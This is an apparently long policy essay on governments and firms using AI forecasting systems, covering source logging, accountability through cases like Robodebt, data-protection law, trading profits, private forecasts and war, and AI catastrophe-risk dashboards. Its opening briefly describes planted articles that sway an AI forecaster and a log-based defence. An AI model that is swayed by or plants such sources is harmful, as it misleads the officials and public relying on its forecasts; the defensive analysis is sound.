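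Zhang and Stadie suggest monitoring the evidence instead of the forecasts. An institution could log every source a system reads, then repeat important forecasts without the most influential one. If a forecast of 70% falls to 20% when one new article is removed, someone should confirm the story before anyone acts. If an article later turned out to be false, staff could also use the log to find every other forecast that relied on it. Nobody has yet measured how well this works. Zhang and Stadie found that the supervising model in the rebuilt Bridgewater system noted weak sourcing in 29% of attacked runs but rarely changed the forecast, so a rule for acting on such warnings might help.

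Comparing the Tether forecast with a market price would have exposed the error immediately. But people can manipulate prices too, and if most traders rely on similar AI systems, the price may contain the same error. Many of an institution's questions will have no market. Asking ten people to check 100 of its 10,000 forecasts would cost \$60,000–75,000 at RAND's rates, more than all the machine forecasts together. A random sample of 100 would miss any particular forecast 99% of the time, so the money is better spent checking forecasts that could trigger a costly decision or that have moved sharply because of one source.

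## Who answers for a public decision based on a machine forecast

Suppose a planted article pushes a forecast above a ministry's threshold, and the ministry spends \$10 million on a stockpile it didn't need. A parliament can't question the model about that, so it will want to question a person. In Britain that person is the minister. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), a November 10 lecture by Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, describes the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case. The principle treats an official's decision as the minister's own, because civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister's. Romeo calls it the core principle under which the service still works. An official who buys a stockpile because of a forecast therefore does so in the minister's name, and the minister can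 defend the purchase only if the official can explain it.

### Persons and events

How much explanation the public can demand depends partly on what the forecast is about. If a forecast that a claimant will commit fraud is wrong, one identifiable person loses money or liberty and may have a claim under data-protection or discrimination law. Véliz's worry about prediction as a means of control is also strongest for forecasts about individuals.

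A forecast of whether a border will close before June is about an event. A mistake in it may do far more harm in total than a mistake in a forecast about one person, but no individual is its subject, so the checks are the ordinary ones on government: parliamentary questions, audits, and court rulings on whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally.

A forecast about an event can become a forecast about people, depending on how an institution uses it. For example, the police might use a forecast of unrest in a town to decide whom to stop. Institutions should therefore classify forecasts by how they use the answer as well as by how they word the question.

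### Why accuracy is not enough

Someone who loses a benefit needs reasons to find any mistake in the decision, and a way to contest it to get the mistake corrected. A very accurate procedure can lack both. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical US state that drops its age limit for driving and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But teenagers who fail the risk test can't find out why, so they can't appeal effectively, and families can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify. An age limit predicts accidents less accurately, but everyone knows how it works and it treats everyone alike.

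*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the question of legitimacy, whether a system should have power over people at all, comes before the question of fairness, which is about how it uses that power. People who start by debating fairness have already assumed that the system should have the power.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct matters more than seeing inside the algorithm. That seems right for forecasts. A list of troop movements and suspended trains might explain why a border could close, but publishing a language model's billions of parameters would not. The ministry also has to explain why a 70% chance was high enough to act on, which depends on how it weighs a false alarm against a closure it failed to prepare for. The decision may have been justified even if the border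 stays open.

There is little evidence on whether the public would accept such decisions, and most of it concerns decisions about individual people. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the constituents surveyed by Chaney, an Australian MP, were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. These constituents took part in a consultation, so they may not be typical. *Decoding Transparency* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, describes public attitudes to AI in policing as cautious and strongly influenced by how much people already trust the police.

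An experiment published in 2020 by the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich is closer to the case of policy forecasts. They asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians, AI, or both together. People tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the decision process and its results, but thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. These findings are encouraging for a ministry that keeps an official in charge, but no participant had lost anything because of a wrong forecast.

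### The case against predicting people

Wang and colleagues, two of whom wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, apply the term "predictive optimization" to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight. One was COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant awaiting trial will be arrested again or miss a court date. Another helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

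They looked for seven flaws in each of eight systems and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. The last column of the table is not theirs, because their definition covers only forecasts about individuals.

| Flaw | Example about persons | Does it apply to events? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A high bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending likelier | Often |
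| The measured target differs from the real goal | Arrests stand in for crimes | Yes |
| The system meets conditions unlike its training data | In some places violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in a tool's data | Yes |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 | Partly |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged some groups more often | Only indirectly |
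| People can't contest the result | Defendants can't correct the records COMPAS uses | In another form |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Yes |

Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard for legitimacy without adopting a full theory of it. A system must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promised, because the public accepted it on the basis of those promises. Since the flaws recur and technical repairs don't remove them, Wang and colleagues want developers to prove that each new system avoids these flaws, so that critics no longer have to prove harm case by case. In the version published in 2024, they word the main claim a little differently, saying that the approach fails "on its own terms".

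The evidence behind the 56 out of 56 figure is uneven. Many entries rely on evidence about a similar system elsewhere or on the researchers' own analysis, partly because developers disclose so little. Human judges also rely on poor proxies and make errors, so the software's flaws alone can't show that a court would do better without it. Wang and colleagues partly accept this point, saying a flawed system may count as legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

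### How much applies to events

The first flaw that Wang and colleagues discuss is often less serious for forecasts of events. Earlier researchers had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues found no real decision about people that worked like this, but decisions about events can come closer. Buying a stockpile of medicine doesn't change whether an overseas factory fails, so a ministry that knows what the stockpile would do mainly needs the chance of failure. If the ministry is considering a subsidy to keep the factory open, it again faces the problem of causal forecasts, because the subsidy could change that chance.

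The arithmetic behind unequal errors has no direct counterpart for events. Suppose a calibrated system gives each person either a 60% or a 10% chance of reoffending, and a court detains those at 60%.

| Group of 100 people | Rated 60% | Rated 10% | Would not reoffend | Detained although they would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 65 | 20 (31%) |
| B | 10 | 90 | 85 | 4 (5%) |

A given rating implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, yet people who would not reoffend are about six times as likely to be detained if they belong to group A. Short of perfect prediction, no calibrated system can equalise these detention rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. The theorem doesn't apply to a forecast about a border, because that forecast doesn't rate individuals. Forecasts can still affect groups indirectly. If the news covers one province badly, a system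 may miss floods there more often, and its people will get less help.

Both kinds of forecast have limited accuracy, but buyers can check it more easily when the forecasts are about events. The health-software company Epic advertised a tool for predicting sepsis with a score of 0.76–0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before a 2021 study measured 0.63. A forecasting tournament would soon expose an exaggeration of that size, but a ministry could miss it for years on its own questions if nobody there compared the forecasts with what happened.

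A forecast is harder to contest when it isn't about a particular person. A claimant can point out an error in their own file, such as a wrong address, but a haulier who loses business because a ministry moved its supplies away from a border early may never learn that a forecast existed. Auditors, opposition politicians or rival forecasters therefore have to challenge it, and they need to see the forecast and its evidence to do so.

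Wang and colleagues' general presumption of illegitimacy therefore doesn't apply to event forecasts, though their view of who should prove what still does. They ask for more justification when a government is deciding, the consequences are severe, people have no alternative, or the decision imposes a burden. By those tests, an official who uses a forecast to order extra blankets needs very little justification, while one who uses it to close a province's schools should be able to show how the system has done on similar questions.

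### Robodebt

Australia's welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, is one of the best-documented failures of automated government. Its software took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the pay the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Someone who earned A\$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A\$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which they truthfully reported nothing. The department then asked them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back, in some cases for benefits paid as far back as 2010–11.

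The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how warnings did not reach the people who could have stopped the Robodebt scheme. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 among 51 budget proposals from one portfolio. The submission mentioned neither income averaging nor the Department of Social Services' advice that it was unlawful. The Ombudsman investigated after public criticism and found in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme continued while numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke social security law. It then cancelled the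 debts and repaid what it had collected through averaging.

A royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 and sent six names to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who was social services minister when the scheme began. In 2026 the NACC found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

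Taxpayers bore most of the cost. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A\$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026, on top of about A\$112 million distributed in 2022. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new payment averages roughly A\$3,800 each.

The government has made more progress on procedural reforms than on rules for automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals say whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. The anti-corruption body says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman. The royal commission also called for a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations,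 and algorithms open to independent experts. The government was still developing this framework in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four disclosed on their websites that they did so.

A similar problem appeared in aged care in November 2025, when a mandatory tool began setting older people's funding levels from data collected by human assessors, who could not override it. On September 7, 2026, Kate Chaney introduced a bill to require human oversight and a right to review across government, but her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards.

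Robodebt is only a partial guide to machine forecasting because it applied a fixed rule to the past and forecast nothing. The rule was unlawful, so better data science would not have fixed the scheme. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is somewhat closer because it involved a predictive algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that the system, introduced in 2013, led to 30,000 parents being wrongly accused of fraud, and that the prime minister and cabinet resigned over it. Both cases are also limited as guides because they concerned individuals, who in Robodebt at least received a letter they could dispute.

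The officials' behaviour is more relevant to forecasting than the software is, because a ministry could repeat it with a forecast. The officials treated an average as a fact about each case, and some of them withheld an unwelcome opinion from the people whose job was to weigh it.

### What the law requires

Most of the rules that mention automation protect individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore can't avoid the article simply by having someone sign off on every score. Britain loosened its version of the article in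 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but lets people contest them and ask for human intervention.

The EU's AI Act already bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It classes systems that judge eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and requires record-keeping and human oversight for them. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amended timetable delays them until December 2, 2027. A system that forecasts border closures would generally not count as high-risk unless officials used it to assess particular people.

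Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish a description of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security. These tools could include event forecasters. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and keep humans accountable for it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or critical infrastructure, so a system that forecasts power failures could qualify.

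Both sets of guidance are about tools. A department could publish an excellent description of its forecasting system without recording why an official ignored a particular forecast.

### What to write down

The royal commission recommended standards for documenting important government decisions, and asked the two welfare departments to record the basis for their assumptions when they design schemes to recover money. Forecasts need similar documentation. In the earlier example, a health ministry should buy a \$10 million stockpile if the chance of an official shortage listing is above about 18%. The ministry's record might read as follows.

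| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the regulator list the drug as in short supply for 60 days in a row before the end of next year? |
| Rule, set beforehand | Buy if the chance is above 18% |
| System | Supplier, model version, settings, date |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the sources, with the most influential ones marked |
| Forecast | 22%, the median of five runs, with all five attached |
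| Decision and reason | Don't buy. The factory has passed an inspection, and the result is still confidential. Official's own estimate: 12% |
| Later score | No listing. Machine 0.048, official 0.014 |

The ministry needs to save the output and the sources at the time, because the supplier may replace the model within months and web pages change. If the ministry also records the official's own number, it could check after a hundred such cases whether overruling the machine had improved the forecasts.

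Software can fill in most of this for thousands of forecasts at almost no cost. Officials would have to write reasons only when a forecast could change a decision. Even that could become a ritual. Romeo gives an example of civil service rules producing a result that, she suggests, nobody intended. When she joined, she was given an office with six armchairs by mistake, and by the end of her second day the facilities team had replaced them with four chairs without arms, to match her grade.

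Some records will have to stay secret for a time, as the inspection result would here. The royal commission thought governments overuse this excuse, and wanted Cabinet documents kept confidential only where doing so serves an identifiable public interest. A ministry could release the forecast and its score once the question has resolved, and withhold only the sensitive evidence.

### Hiding behind the number, or picking it

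An official who writes "the system gave 22%" has explained very little. Someone chose the 18% threshold based on a view about how much the government should spend to keep patients from going without a medicine, and the forecast can't supply that view. Officials also have a reason to follow the forecast even when they know better. If they follow it and things go wrong, the supplier will share the blame, but if they overrule it, they will take the blame alone. A ministry can reduce this temptation by requiring officials to give a reason for following a forecast as well as for rejecting one, and by reviewing some of the decisions that turned out well.

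The opposite trick is to keep asking until a convenient number comes up. Suppose most runs put the chance of a listing at around 15%, but one run in ten comes out above 18%. An official who wants the stockpile and asks ten times has a

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

chance of getting at least one forecast that justifies it. At FutureSearch's default price, the ten runs cost \$20–50. Rewording the question slightly each time would probably improve the odds.

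Something like this happened to the legal advice on Robodebt. According to the royal commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the Ombudsman received a 2014 legal opinion against income averaging together with a 2017 opinion that was wrong and had been shaped by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. A covering explanation falsely claimed that the 2014 opinion was about a different proposal, and officials withheld the instructions that would have shown that the claim was false.

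To prevent it, a ministry can register each question and its threshold before anyone runs the system, and have the supplier log every run on the ministry's account. An official could still try out wordings on a personal account. To check for that, an auditor can run the registered question twenty times on the saved evidence, in several wordings, for \$40–100. If the results cluster between 12% and 17% but the file records 25%, the auditor should ask the official where the 25% came from.

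## Who gains if the best forecasts are private

An official who acts on a forecast may have to explain it to an auditor, but a hedge fund or a foreign ministry can keep its forecasts secret. The value of secrecy depends on what the forecast is for. A flood forecast protects a town just as well if the next town has it too, while a forecast of a share price makes money only until other traders reach the same forecast. Trading profits are therefore some indication of how large an advantage better forecasting brings and how long it lasts.

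### What AI traders have earned

A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned \$35 into \$2 million on Kalshi in seven months. To do that, he would have had to double his money about every two weeks, a rate that would have turned the \$2 million into more than \$100 billion in another seven months. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever getting from \$35 to \$2 million, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless a great many people tried. But this is the founder's own account of his success, reported in Astral Codex Ten, and the easy money had run out by the time he gave it.

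Small markets limit what even a very good forecaster can earn. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a February 2026 simulation in which the company's system compared its forecasts with prices in 153 Kalshi markets and tried to spread \$100,000 over the 24 most promising bets. It could invest only about half of the money because there were too few offers at acceptable prices. Its largest disagreement with the market was over whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month. The system forecast a 45% chance while the market price implied 6%, but it could bet only \$60.

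In an outside test with real money, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models \$10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model lost between 16% and 31% of its money. On Polymarket, where the models could search for markets instead of using a fixed list, their average loss over the last four weeks was about 1%, but they traded only about a third as often. Trading itself is expensive, since a model that buys a contract at 50 cents and can sell it for only 48 immediately loses 4%.

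This is better evidence than a founder's story because the researchers reported every account, including the worst. But the test lasted only eight weeks, and the models had simple scaffolds and are now about a year old. The test shows that a good general model isn't automatically a profitable trader, but it doesn't show how the specialised systems would have done.

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth \$67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post their own prices and wait, while unsuccessful ones tended to accept prices others posted. FlowingData's *more people losing money in prediction markets* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post analysis, adds that many of the big winners appeared to be professionals who placed thousands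 or millions of bets automatically. But automated trading needn't involve an AI forecaster, and Akey and colleagues warn that the winners' modest consistency from month to month may not reflect skill.

The stock market is large enough to absorb far more money. On August 5, 2025, FutureSearch forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 and simulated a portfolio that bet on the shares that looked cheapest and against those that looked most expensive. According to FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, by May 2026 the portfolio had earned 21% a year more than general market movements would explain. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much returns fluctuate, was 3.1. A portfolio picked without skill would do that well over nine months less than once in 200 tries. But many firms test many portfolios and advertise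 the successes, and nobody had to make these trades at real prices. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the forecasting tool.

Independent studies are less encouraging. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a test by Steven Edwards in which a language model chose shares while playing 100 different kinds of investor. The portfolio beat its benchmark by 9.65% a year, but Edwards attributed this to its heavy holdings of large technology companies during an AI boom. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports a test by Tsinghua University researchers that hid the names of Chinese companies so that models couldn't rely on remembered prices. The market index gained 36.9% in a little over two years, while the best model gained 85.3% and the worst lost 24.2%, so an investor would have had to know in advance which model to use.

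### Why cheap research doesn't make everyone equal

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that market prices can't reflect all available information if information is costly. If prices did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and there would be no research for prices to reflect. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

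Suppose a trader could earn \$1 million a year by being the only one to study a market. If $n$ equally good traders study it, each earns \$1 million divided by $n^2$, because they share the profits and also make prices more accurate. If research costs each trader \$10,000 a year, traders will keep entering until there are ten of them, each just covering that cost. If AI cuts the cost to \$100, there will be a hundred traders, and their combined earnings before costs will fall from \$100,000 to \$10,000. Prices will become much more accurate, and anyone will be able to read them for free.

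Real markets show some of this pattern. *Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* tested 15 machine-learning models on daily share prices. Before trading costs, the best ones would have earned abnormal returns of up to 24% a year in 1970–1987, but only 9% in 1988–2024. Tests on old data can also exaggerate what a new method would earn today. Stanford's business school describes an AI analyst that would have beaten 93% of fund managers between 1990 and 2020. If those managers had also had the tool, competition would have removed much of the gain.

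Cheap research doesn't help a trader whose rivals have information that nobody else can buy, and it can make that information more valuable. Suppose a payments company's private records would let it earn \$5 on each of 10,000 small forecasting questions. If an analyst's time costs \$50 a question, the company won't use the records this way. If an AI can do the work for \$1 a question, the company makes \$40,000, and rivals who copy its method still won't have the records.

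Computing power matters too when forecasts need constant updating. FutureSearch put the cost of analysing the S&P 500 once at \$10,000 or more. Doing that every trading day would cost about \$2.5 million a year, which a large fund could afford and most people couldn't.

In a market, trading on a private forecast moves the price, which partly reveals the forecast to everyone else. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests that this works best where a lot of money is at stake. None of the election models it tested would have profited against Kalshi's presidential markets, which drew more than \$200 million. The one model that clearly beat Kalshi did so on individual House seats, where there was very little trading. When a ministry forecasts how far a rival will go in trade talks, the forecast doesn't move any price, so the rival may never learn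 of it.

### How a private forecast can cause a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war instead of agreeing to a settlement that would leave both sides better off by avoiding the destruction. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its strength or resolve, and a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. Both think A would have a 50% chance of winning. A expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so if B makes a final offer of 40, A accepts and B keeps 60.

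Now suppose that A gets a much better forecast, which half the time gives A a 75% chance of winning and half the time a 25% chance. B knows that A has the forecast but not what it is. If the forecast is 75%, A will refuse anything below 65. If it is 25%, A will accept 15. B could guarantee peace by offering 65 and keeping 35. If B offers 15, half the time it keeps 85, and half the time it fights a war from which it expects 25 − 10 = 15. That averages 50, so B offers 15 and accepts a 50% chance of war.

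| Who sees the forecast | B's offer | Chance of war | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | none | 40 | 60 |
| Only A | 15 | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 65 or 15 | none | 40 | 60 |

Here the private forecast gains A nothing on average and leaves B worse off by 10. A can't solve the problem by announcing that its forecast is 75%, because A would want to say that whatever the forecast was. A forecaster that both sides trust could solve it by giving them the same number. The same arithmetic applies to a lawsuit or a strike, where fighting costs legal fees or wages.

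If A's forecast could only be 55% or 45%, B would do better to make the safe offer of 45, so A would gain 5 and there would be no war. In this example, a private forecast leads to war only if it can move A's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points in either direction. A public forecast could therefore prevent the war even if it isn't as good as A's, as long as A's adds little to it.

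Sharing forecasts wouldn't prevent every war, and could sometimes start one. Fearon also considered states that can't commit to an agreement. If states A and B both learn that A's chance of winning a war between them will rise from 50% to 90% within five years, B may attack now, because A can't credibly promise not to demand more later. The forecast may also depend on hidden weapons or plans, which neither side would reveal to a shared system.

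### How long a lead lasts

Alexander puts specialised forecasters six months ahead of general chatbots, down from 9–12 months in his July essay. These are one writer's estimates, but FutureSearch's own benchmark gives them some support. Its production system scored 0.1217 (lower is better), and FutureSearch reported a lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest general model in its comparison. A newer general model, Claude Opus 5, then scored 0.120 by itself, though its more recent training data may have given it some advantage. FutureSearch now leads with 0.116, from a combination of forecasts that includes one made with Opus 5.

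The specialised forecasting companies, then, have little protection from the AI companies whose models they use. This spreads access to good forecasts as long as AI companies sell their best models to everyone. If an AI company kept its best model to itself, its customers and the forecasting companies would both fall behind.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, would limit that power. Mantic's low-cost forecaster is based on Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines, which makes that model, said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would release the weights under a permissive licence after outside safety tests. Artificial Analysis calculated in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that this would make it the highest-scoring open model from outside China. But its 594 billion parameters would take up 594 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than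 an ordinary computer has.

Someone who downloaded the model would also lack Mantic's archive and training. According to Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, the training rewarded the model partly for matching forecasts from a group of leading models, so Mantic relied on access to expensive models to train this cheap one.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that computing power will matter more as AI takes over the work of building epistemic tools. It expresses some concern that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political influence and use that to stay ahead. An AI company could use an unreleased model to forecast the prices of thousands of shares before trading them, or a bill's chances of passing before deciding whom to lobby. It could also learn from its customers' questions. If forty hospitals asked about a shortage of the same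 drug in one week, the company would have information about the shortage that had not been published.

A state could add secret intelligence to its forecasts and use them to buy grain before a shortage became widely known, or to press a demand when a rival government was about to lose its majority. These examples are hypothetical. The owner of a forecast would gain most if it had private data and the power to act on the forecast, since others can soon match a forecast that relies only on public information.

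### Public forecasts, subsidies and disclosure

Public forecasts are best at reducing a private forecaster's advantage when that advantage comes from better research on public information. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that traders won't pay for a forecast that everyone sees at once, so a government or charity would have to. A public service also can't answer questions that a government needs to keep private, such as how little its creditors might accept in debt talks.

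Subsidised access to private forecasts would help poorer governments. If fifty of them each bought 10,000 forecasts a year at \$2–5 per forecast, the total cost would be \$1–2.5 million a year, which is small for an aid programme. Trained staff and good local data would be harder to provide. A government that didn't want a foreign supplier to see its questions might prefer to run a less accurate open model on its own servers.

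Charities and journalists could use subsidised forecasts to check official claims. Households that used them to trade would probably still lose, because professionals would have similar forecasts, faster systems and more money. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most users already end up betting against professional traders.

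Requiring companies to publish every forecast would remove much of their reason to produce them. A more sensible rule would require AI companies to disclose how well their unreleased models forecast, whether they trade on the results, and whether they use customers' questions to trade. FutureSearch already publishes its accuracy while keeping how its system works secret. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but small budgets could focus on publicly testing other people's tools, which might cost less than building their own.

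Market regulators also need to tell good forecasting from trading on inside information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that longshot bets in Polymarket's military markets won 52% of the time, which it treats as a sign of insider trading. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits. Both could be right, since insiders may make only a few well-timed bets and not be among the largest winners. As AI traders become common, an insider could claim that an AI suggested the bet. To check the claim, a regulator could ask for a log of the forecast and its sources, dated before the trade.

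No such rule would bind a foreign ministry. Other governments can reduce its advantage only by improving their own forecasts or by paying for public forecasts good enough that the ministry's private ones add little.

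## Whether better forecasts would help the world handle advanced AI

Even rival governments could gain from sharing forecasts about advanced AI, because a serious disaster could harm all of them. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for building AI forecasters in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They see rapid AI progress as the main source of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. But they think some uses of AI would reduce that risk, such as detecting new pathogens or helping rivals negotiate and verify agreements.

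Forecasting is on their list for two reasons. It could give people time to prepare for new technologies and their strategic effects. And if rivals trusted the same AI system because of its track record, its forecasts could bring their expectations closer together.

Companies will probably build most of these tools eventually, so the argument depends on timing. Suppose AI that can help design a pandemic virus arrives in March, and AI that can reliably spot dangerous DNA orders arrives in May. Speeding up the screening tool by three months would put the defence in place first. People can speed up such tools by collecting data, building scaffolds, making the tools easy to use, or persuading AI companies to set aside computing power. Anyone can start this work, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think about 30% of the people who work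 on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

In its later essay on using AI to build these tools, Forethought expects the main difficulty to shift from building them to getting people to trust the right ones and making them accurate on questions whose answers are hard to check. Many useful tools could already run on today's models, but nobody has put in the work to build them. Once AI does most of that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. A mediocre tool that becomes popular early could stay popular by recommending itself. Forethought considers forecasting one of the easier cases, because a system can earn trust through its record, but it makes an exception for very long-run forecasts. Many questions about existential risk require such forecasts.

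### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family (FRI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The system runs weekly, and each model does its own web research (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The dashboard shows the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

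A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares the models' forecasts with those of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered similar questions in May and June.

| By the end of | AI-caused, models | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, models | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
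| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' figures imply an AI risk of about 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. If that pattern is right, governments have a few years to prepare for the most dangerous period. But the models' estimates of the risk differ. Opus 5 put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, which is lower than the experts' figure, and GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%.

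Close agreement wouldn't have proved much either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. AIRO's models can search the web, which Kauk's couldn't, but their searches can lead them to the same polls.

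AIRO also estimates how the risk changes if AI improves quickly. The models forecast that the best ECI score in March 2027 would be 176. If the score is instead at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This conditional forecast doesn't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a similar factor, because rapid progress might also be a sign of something else that raises the risk, such as weak regulation.

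The white paper that FRI published with AIRO includes preliminary forecasts for several policy scenarios, which are closer to what a government needs. An earlier study of human forecasts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, shows how such forecasts could be useful. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, but fell to 0.4% if those models also had safeguards and the law required companies to screen DNA orders. If the experts are right, these measures would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average (the drop of 1.1 percentage points multiplied by 100,000 deaths), which a ministry could compare with their cost.

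### Why nobody can grade the main forecast

Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that setting a deadline and waiting is not a very satisfactory way to test a forecast of everyone's death. People would also learn little from waiting if the catastrophe didn't happen. The experts' forecast gives a 98% chance of reaching the end of 2050 without an AI-caused catastrophe and the models' gives 94%, so a safe outcome would favour the experts by a ratio of only 98 to 94.

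A less accurate forecaster can have the better score for decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to happen, and until it did, someone who forecast roughly 0% every year would have a better record than someone who correctly forecast 2%.

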